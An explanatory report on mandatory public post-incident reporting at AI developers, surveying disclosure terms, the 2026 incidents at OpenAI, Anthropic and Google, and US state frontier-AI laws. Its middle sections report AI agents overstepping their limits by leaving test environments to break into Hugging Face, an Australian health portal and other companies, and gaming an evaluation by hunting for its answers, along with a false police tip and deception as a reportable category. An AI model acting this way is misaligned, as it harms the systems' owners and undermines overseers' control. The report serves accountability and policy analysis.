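# Mandatory public reports after security incidents at AI developers, and who can require them

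## What a post-incident report is and what it means to require one

A post-incident report, also called an after-action report, is an organisation's written account of a security incident. It explains what happened and why, what the incident affected, and what the organisation has changed since. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, recommends that organisations finish every recovery by preparing one. That recommendation does not include sharing the report outside the organisation.

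Most companies' post-incident reports are of interest to their customers and perhaps their shareholders. When the company develops AI models, people with no connection to it can also have good reason to want an account of what went wrong. AI developers hold model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They also operate AI agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision, and in 2026 some of those agents got into other organisations' computers.

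### Notification, regulator report, publication

People tend to confuse three duties with similar names. A *notification* is a short notice to the people or organisations affected by an incident. A *regulator report* is an account the company gives to a public authority, which may keep it confidential. *Publication* means making the post-incident report, or a redacted version, available to anyone.

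Northmere is an invented company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. Early in March, someone steals an access key from one of its contractors. Over a weekend, the thief uses the key to copy the contact details of 40,000 customers and then to reach a server that holds the weights of Northmere's newest model. The server's logs show a very large transfer to an address outside the company. Northmere's security team notices on Tuesday, cancels the key and starts to investigate. A week later, the company notifies the 40,000 customers that someone has copied their names and email addresses, and warns them to be wary of unexpected messages. The notification is accurate, but it doesn't mention the server or the transfer. Northmere also sends its regulator six pages about the key, the server and the transfer, which the regulator files as confidential.

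If the law requires only those two things, Northmere has complied in full without publishing anything. A few officials have read the six pages. Northmere's customers do not know that the weights may have been taken, and another developer that uses the same contractor does not know that the contractor's keys never expired.

Official and industry documents use the words differently, which makes it easy to mistake one duty for another. NIST puts regulators under "notification", together with affected customers, employees and partners, and treats communication with the public as a separate activity. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice to a government body or other authority.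 The paper distinguishes this from voluntary information sharing and from containing an incident, but it has no separate category for publication. A developer could do everything in that scheme and still be in Northmere's position. When a law or a company promises "reporting", it is therefore worth checking who receives the report, since that may not include the public.

The public report and the regulator's report also need not contain the same material. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which covers models that developers use in-house, suggests that developers give more detailed information in non-public reports to regulators or trusted evaluators. If incidents were handled the same way, Northmere would publish a shorter account and give the six pages only to the regulator.

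### Four kinds of incident

An outsider who asks for a report on "the breach" may mean any of four things, two of which need defining. *Exfiltration* is copying data out of the systems where it is meant to stay, as in the theft of model weights. A *credential compromise* occurs when an unauthorised person or program obtains a password, access key, token or signing key.

| Incident | Who suffers | Who probably notices first |
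|---|---|---|
| An intruder in the developer's systems | The developer, and the customers, staff or partners whose data the intruder reads | The developer's security team in about half of cases, otherwise an outsider or the intruder |
| Theft of model weights | The developer, and anyone against whom the thief later uses the model | The developer, if it watches outgoing traffic; otherwise perhaps nobody for months |
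| Credential compromise | The owners of whatever accounts and systems the credential opens | The developer, a service provider, or the owner of a misused account |
| The developer's own agent entering someone else's systems | The owner of those systems, and its users | The owner of those systems |

One event can fall into several rows. Northmere had an intruder, a compromised credential and probably a theft of weights in a single weekend. A rule limited to intrusions into customer data would have covered only the least serious part of the incident.

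The figures on how break-ins are discovered come from companies of all sorts. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's breach-investigation business, worked on during 2025. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, an outside party notified it in 34%, and the attacker notified it in the other 14%, as ransomware gangs do. These cases were serious enough for someone to call in investigators, so they may not be typical of all intrusions. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Foreign intelligence services are among the parties with the most reason to want a frontier model's weights.

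Long delays in detecting an intrusion also make the eventual report less complete. In Mandiant's cases involving one stealthy backdoor, intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, but logs are normally kept for only 90 days. By the time anyone investigates, the records showing how the intruder got in are gone, so an honest report may have to give the cause as unknown.

NIST notes that service providers sometimes detect problems before their customers do, because they can compare events across many customers. Automated monitoring inside AI services also has gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers production incidents in general, not only security breaches, but it suggests that a reporting duty triggered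 only by alerts from the developer's own systems would miss many incidents.

The gap is probably widest for agents. The owner of a system that an agent has broken into sees an intrusion, while the developer may see only an agent doing its task. NIST advises every organisation to give outsiders a way to report that one of its machines is attacking theirs. OpenAI acknowledged some of the 2026 agent incidents only after third parties had made them public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The developer is also the source of the intrusion and holds the logs that would explain it.

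### Revocable credentials, irrecoverable weights

A stolen key works only until the company cancels it, and the company can choose when to do that. Northmere cancels its key and issues a new one. Disabling breached accounts and changing passwords are routine steps in NIST's guidance, but they do not undo what the thief has already done. Someone still has the contact details, and a skilled intruder may have left other ways in. NIST acknowledges that against the most sophisticated attackers, a company may even have to replace its hardware.

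Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when developers release a model for anyone to download, no one can roll back all the copies. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, a developer that hosts a model itself can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, cut off an abuser, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. Whoever has that copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run with less computing power, and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

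Both works are about deliberate release, but their reasoning also applies to stolen weights, because it depends only on a copy being outside the developer's control. Theft is worse in one respect, because hosting sites can take down a public copy, which at least keeps it from casual users, but they can't take down a thief's private copy. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting AI data centres from hostile states, ranks the commercial loss below the thief's ability to remove the safety training and the developer's loss of any say in who uses the model or for what.

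After a credential compromise, a warning within hours lets other people cancel keys that the same thief may hold, and once they have done so, most of the details are harmless. Stolen model weights can't be recovered however quickly the theft is reported, but others can still learn from a report which model was stolen and what it can do, and that information stays useful for as long as the model is dangerous. Waiting for injuries before requiring a report makes little sense, because by then the chance to prepare has passed. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues, partly for this reason, that model theft should be reportable even if no harm has followed.

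### What publication is for, and why companies resist it

A published report can reach potential victims whom the company cannot identify and so cannot notify. Northmere had email addresses for its 40,000 customers, but it cannot know which hospital or bank someone may attack next year with the help of its stolen model. Anyone who reads that unknown people have the model can at least take precautions.

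A public report lets other developers look for the same fault in their own systems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with security and policy experts, found that failures and attacks discovered by one organisation often remain unknown to others until they recur. It proposes a trusted channel among developers and governments rather than publication. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared some information privately under an agreement signed in March 2025. Such an arrangement may well work better than a public report for the companies in it, since they can exchange details that nobody would publish, but it gives no information to anyone outside it, including other developers.

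The strongest case for publication is that it lets the public judge the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable in complex systems. If that is right, people need to know the details of an incident, not just that it happened, to judge whether the developer was careless. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a full account of an agent incident should answer, including how the company detected the breach and how long that took, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, how quickly it told those affected, and whether any of the harm is continuing. They add that much of the useful analysis of a 2026 incident came from people outside government, including employees of rival companies, who could contribute only because the discussion was public.

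Companies have four main reasons to withhold incident reports. The most defensible is that a report can help attackers. Incident records may describe weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed, and NIST tells organisations to restrict access to them. A related worry is that explaining how someone reached the model weights may reveal trade secrets about how the developer trains or serves its models. Both arguments concern particular passages and when to publish them, and neither obviously justifies publishing nothing.

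Lawsuits also give companies a reason to limit what they put in a report. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers now direct much of the response to breaches in the United States, largely because of their supposed ability to keep what the investigation produces confidential, particularly in any later lawsuit. A company that expects to hand its forensic report to a plaintiff has a motive to include little when writing it.

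Reputation is another reason for developers to stay silent. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. A developer may therefore sincerely favour openness and still be worse off if it discloses first. Fear of lawsuits and bad press explains why asking developers to report is seldom enough, and why a common duty could suit even some of the companies it binds, though it gives the public no reason to prefer silence.

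### What it means to compel a report

Compelling a report means ensuring that a company faces a definite consequence if it doesn't report. One way is to impose a legal duty, which a court or an authority can order the company to perform. Such a duty has a *trigger*, the condition that starts it, and usually a *reporting clock*, the time the company has to report after a defined starting point, such as discovery of the incident. The duty may cover only some companies. Several recent laws apply to "frontier developers", those that build the most capable models, and define them by computing power, revenue or both.

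Most legal duties get their force from a penalty. A fine for failing to report works only if someone is likely to discover the failure and the fine is larger than what the company expects to save by keeping quiet. If there is no penalty, compliance depends on the company's wish to be seen obeying the law.

The third way to require reports needs no statute. A customer, an insurer or the operator of a marketplace can make reports a condition of something the company needs, and withdraw it if no report comes. Gekker and colleagues suggest tying market access or permission to deploy models to security targets. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, an interest the paper discloses. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for federal use, is a working example. Under the rules in its *Incident Response* (2026), providers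 should produce after-action reports and keep applying the lessons. The rules do not call for publication, so a party that wants public reports has to require publication explicitly.

A company's own promise to publish reports does not count as compulsion in this sense. In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a policy of publishing cases in which its models misbehave, with targets of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a little more investigation. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI set no fixed timetable for complex cases, and its own staff decide which cases warrant disclosure. Such a policy can produce good reports, but nobody outside the company can insist on one.

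Anyone who wants a published account of an incident at an AI developer therefore has to find out whether a law already in force covers that developer and that kind of incident, and whether it requires publication or only a report to a regulator. If no law requires publication, they need to find out who else has enough power over the company to insist on it. Bodies that oversee other parts of the internet have faced the same problem, and their experience is relevant to how a rule for stolen weights and compromised credentials should be written. The rule has to specify what the company may withhold and for how long. Someone also has to decide whether a published report is good enough, and what happens if it is not or if no report appears.

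## How AI developers have disclosed incidents so far

The best-known security failures at AI developers before 2026 reached the public through a newspaper and two anonymous posts. Early in 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from an employee forum. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the public or the police, reasoning that the intruder had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The break-in became public in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in The New York Times.

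That intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Two other developers lost control of model weights in this period, both through people with legitimate access. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model belonging to the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model.

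Both leaks were obvious because the weights were on public websites, but a spy who steals weights has no reason to post them. None of the 2026 disclosures described below reports a theft of weights, which is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Hugging Face: the victim announced it first

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know whose model had carried out the attack. It had already reported the incident to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

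The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them an unreleased research model. The agents went looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July.

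Measured from the alert, OpenAI was quick. It told the victim after one day and published after two. The technical report also describes earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and added restrictions, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, the company could argue that it starts on 20 July, while a critic could argue for 5 July, although no outsider had yet suffered a break-in on the scale of the later one.

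In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the earlier warnings. An update on 28 July added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. More detail came after considerable outside pressure. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the company about how it secured and monitored its tests. By then Hugging Face had published a fuller post-mortem, to which OpenAI had contributed, as Fortune noted.

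OpenAI's eventual report is far more informative than the first post and answers several of the questions that Arnold and Llerena had listed in July. No one outside the company could easily have faulted the post of 21 July at the time, but if OpenAI had published nothing further, the public would not have known about the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

### Medicare statistics: the government announced it

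After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and test runs and found activity on the websites of four Australian public bodies. The most serious case concerned Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June, OpenAI had given an internal model a research question about spending on medicines, and the model got into the server behind Medicare's statistics portal. It read non-public files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

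The dates are unusually precise because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these messages to reconstruct the sequence, given here in Australian eastern time. The agent broke in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there first looked at the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

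The email came 83 days after the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days because it counts from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when the breach happened. OpenAI had known about the breach for 29 days when the email was sent. It told reporters that it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

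The validation did not produce a reliable account. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later account, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Unless OpenAI used the word in two different senses, the first notice was wrong, which matters because an agency that believes its credentials are safe may not replace them.

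The Australian government was also slow. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and in the messages, staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained about the company's delay and promised to examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion.

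OpenAI apologised four days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it accepts that it should have prevented the access and handled its response better. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted, more specifically, that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting until its investigation was complete.

The three other Australian cases were less serious. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public. OpenAI's published account in September included these minor incidents as well as the one that the prime minister had already announced.

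### Anthropic: searches of its own records

OpenAI's post of 21 July also prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic started reading records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It wrote to the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

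Two of the three organisations replied, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The security firm Irregular had provided the test environments. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular over whether those environments were connected to the internet.

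In August, Anthropic was gathering material for METR, a non-profit evaluator it had asked to review the incidents, when it found a batch of records that its first search had missed. SecurityWeek reported that the batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. By then the company had widened its search to 481 million records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Without the outside review, Anthropic might never have found the January incident.

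On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that it had independently found another incident, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that case but treats it separately because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

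On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions*, about incidents it considered less severe. On 18 July, a small Claude model had been trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, according to the police statement in Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when the company contacted them on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

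Another model had filed 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them because they were all incomplete. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and the White House on 9 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The administration responded the same day by declaring such notices compulsory.

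Anthropic's report did not name the outside bodies because some of them had asked it not to, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A victim may have a fair claim to anonymity, particularly while it is still repairing its systems. But in this case, the public learned which agencies were involved only because the police and the State Department spoke publicly.

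### Google: a newspaper asked

In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a test that Irregular was running. Google found out at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The timing suggests that the incidents were discovered in the reviews that Irregular and its other clients were conducting at the time. Google published nothing until 18 September, when it confirmed a report in The Wall Street Journal.

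According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not told the public about the break-ins because it believed they had caused no harm and because the model had stopped by itself each time it detected that it was in a real system. Google says that it notified the three companies. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google notified authorities, but does not specify which ones or when. If so, Google sent both a notification and a regulator report, or something close to one, without informing the public.

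Google and Anthropic had similar incidents but disclosed them at different speeds. In both cases, a model taking a test built by Irregular was looking for a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name. Anthropic published six days after discovery, while Google took about seven weeks and published only when a newspaper already had the story. Anthropic's case may have looked more serious because one of its models continued after recognising that its target was real. But nobody outside Google could check its claim that its incidents were harmless until they were public.

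### Cathedral: the intruder reported it

The autumn's other major disclosure concerned an intrusion into Anthropic. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting unit DOGE, took part in Anthropic's programme of rewards for people who find security flaws. Its staff tried for several days to break in directly and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in through other firms' business software in under 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and messages in which employees discussed advanced models. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October. The Washington Post made them public that month.

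Anthropic confirmed the intrusion by the startup Cathedral. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, it said the intruders had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but not source code or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Anthropic also informed federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

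The two companies agree on most of what Cathedral accessed but disagree about how much it mattered. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Each has a commercial interest in its version, because Cathedral sells security services to the government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

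The material resembled what an intruder obtained from OpenAI in 2023, which also included employees' discussions of unreleased technology. OpenAI kept that break-in from the public for more than a year. The Cathedral case became public within weeks, largely because Cathedral, the intruder, had written a report and wanted people to read it.

### Dates and delays

Dates in the table without a year are in 2026. "Unclear" may mean that a step happened on an unknown date or not at all.

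| Incident | Date of incident | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | OpenAI was the victim | None to law enforcement | July 2024 |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | EU AI Office, date unclear | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
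| OpenAI's agent at Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one victim still to reach | Unclear | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| Anthropic's false tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Police 7 October, White House 9 October | 9 October |
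| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | State Department 8 October, White House 9 October | 9 October |
| Google's Gemini | May | End of July | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September |
| Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic | Unclear | By early October | Anthropic was the main victim; notice to customers unclear | Unclear | October |

The next table gives the delays between these dates. For Hugging Face, the count starts on the first day of the break-in, and the 19 July alert is taken as the discovery.

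| Incident | From incident to discovery | From discovery to notice | From discovery to publication | What brought publication about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum | Unclear | Not applicable | More than 14 months | A newspaper |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days | The victim's own announcement |
| OpenAI's agent at Services Australia | 54 days | 29 days | 43 days | The prime minister |
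| Anthropic's first three incidents | At least 85 days for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About 7 months | Unclear | About a month | Preparation for an outside review |
| Anthropic's false tip in Philadelphia | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days | Anthropic's report and a police statement |
| Anthropic's visa applications | 4 to 5 months for the earliest | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | Anthropic's report and the press |
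| Google's Gemini | 2 to 3 months | Unclear | About 7 weeks | A newspaper |
| Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic | Unclear | Not applicable | Within weeks | The intruder and a newspaper |

In most of the agent cases, the developer took longer to discover the incident than to make it public afterward. Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have been notified 26 days sooner, but it would still have waited almost two months. To shorten the time before discovery, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their agents or search their records regularly.

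### Who found the incidents, and which remain unknown

Among the outside organisations whose systems developers' own agents entered in these cases, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed the agent itself. Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and the two organisations that replied to Anthropic in July all learned from the developer. Developers found most of the cases by searching old records. OpenAI and Anthropic both started their searches because the Hugging Face incident had become public, so its publication led to the discovery of several incidents that neither the companies nor their victims had known about.

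Each developer decided for itself which incidents to publish. In making that decision, OpenAI's executives in 2023 looked at whether an intruder had taken customer data, and Google in 2026 looked at whether its model had done harm. In September, OpenAI began regular disclosures with six cases, and by October Anthropic was publishing incidents that it judged to have had minimal impact. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in the American state laws, so the decisions to publish were largely voluntary.

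The record is also biased towards companies that searched for incidents and published what they found. Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed one. Other developers may have found incidents and said nothing, or may never have looked. Some victims may have recorded an AI agent's intrusion as an ordinary attack by an unknown hacker. Even Hugging Face, which recognised its intruder as an AI agent, did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they have published would therefore be a mistake, because a company could easily rank worst as a result of searching more thoroughly than the others.

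## Checking whether United States law requires a report

Several American laws can require an AI developer to report a security incident, but none of the main ones requires it to publish a full post-incident report. Under the laws written for frontier AI, developers send short reports to state offices, which keep them confidential. A securities rule comes closest to requiring publication, since it makes listed companies file a brief public statement for investors.

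| Source | What it produces | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI laws | Regulator report | Binding in California, and in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission's incident rule | Publication of a brief filing | Binding on public companies |
| State data breach laws | Notification, and in some states a regulator report | Binding in all 50 states |
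| CIRCIA, the critical infrastructure reporting law | Regulator report | Binding only once a final rule takes effect |
| White House statement of 9 October 2026 | A demand for notification and regulator reports, and for publication in Anthropic's case | Cites no law and names no penalty |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | None of the three | Voluntary |

The state AI laws are a good place to start because they can apply even when the developer is privately owned and no personal data has leaked.

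### Which developers the state laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). That law and New York's RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature replaced the RAISE Act's original text, so older summaries may be wrong. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the new version defines large developers by revenue, as California does, instead of by computing power.

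All three laws apply to frontier developers. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year is "large" and has extra duties. Both kinds must report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for not reporting. California encourages reports about less powerful models but does not require them.

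Outsiders usually can't find out how much computing power a developer has used. From 2027, checking the biggest companies will be easier because New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers registered with them.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report starts with a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in the same words. There are four kinds:

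- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

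The deception category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

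Deception is therefore the only category that a developer has to report before anyone is harmed. Stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. California's legislators added this limit to meet opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes made for that purpose, including one that restricted certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. New York and Illinois then adopted the restricted wording.

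Credential compromise does not appear in the definition. An intrusion into the developer's systems counts only if the intruder reaches the weights and someone is hurt as a result, or if it leads to a catastrophe. When a developer's agent enters someone else's systems, the incident counts if it causes injury or catastrophic harm, or if it meets every part of the deception category.

### Deadlines, recipients and contents

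| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | Has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
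| Yearly summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

A developer in California could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its investigation confirms one. That argument is much weaker in New York and Illinois, where a reasonable belief is enough. OpenAI spent 29 days checking facts before it told Services Australia about the Medicare breach. If the breach had qualified as a critical safety incident, the reasonable-belief standard would have required OpenAI to report it long before those checks were finished. That report would have gone to a state office in America, and none of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim.

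If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This rule shortens the usual deadline but does not widen the definition of a critical safety incident. As the laws are worded, a theft of weights that looks very dangerous but has hurt nobody does not yet meet that definition, so neither deadline applies.

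Summaries of the Illinois law can mislead readers about when incident reporting starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes incident reports in a list of duties that opens with the date 1 January 2028. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that date applies to the safety framework that large developers must publish and to their outside audits. The section on incident reports has no date, so it takes effect with the rest of the Act, a year earlier.

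A developer could comply with a one-paragraph report. The forms that the states must provide require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause, identify who was affected, give a timeline or describe what it has changed. If it learns more later, it may amend its report but does not have to. Arnold and Llerena doubt that such reports would answer the questions that matter after a serious incident.

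The public cannot obtain the reports through public-records requests. The yearly summaries to the governor and the legislature contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. An outsider who suspects that a developer has failed to report an incident probably cannot confirm it.

In all three states, a member of the public can report a critical safety incident through the same system as developers. The state office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review anyone else's. A victim that has traced an attack to a frontier model, as Hugging Face eventually did, could at least report the facts to the office.

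The other possible route to a public reporting requirement is in New York, where the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office consider further "reporting or publication requirements". The Act's examples include information from after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore propose a rule requiring developers to publish post-incident reports, and anyone can ask it to. But the Act does not require the office to do this, and a rule that used the current definition of a critical safety incident would still not cover most thefts of model weights.

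### The test applied to the Hugging Face breach

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The definition is the same in all three states, so the answer should also hold for a similar breach in New York or Illinois after 1 January.

OpenAI is a frontier developer, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists it among the companies that SB 53 governs. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury in the breach, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. That rules out every category of reportable incident except deception, which Arnold and Llerena examine one element at a time.

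Arnold and Llerena first ask whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents got around the restrictions on them and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may just have been using every available means to complete the task. The answer could depend on whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing, which outsiders did not know when the two were writing in July.

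The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a test, but it was meant to measure their hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, so they think the exclusion arguably does not apply.

They find it hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. Because the breach caused no injuries and limited financial loss, they consider it far from the mass casualties or enormous damage the law describes.

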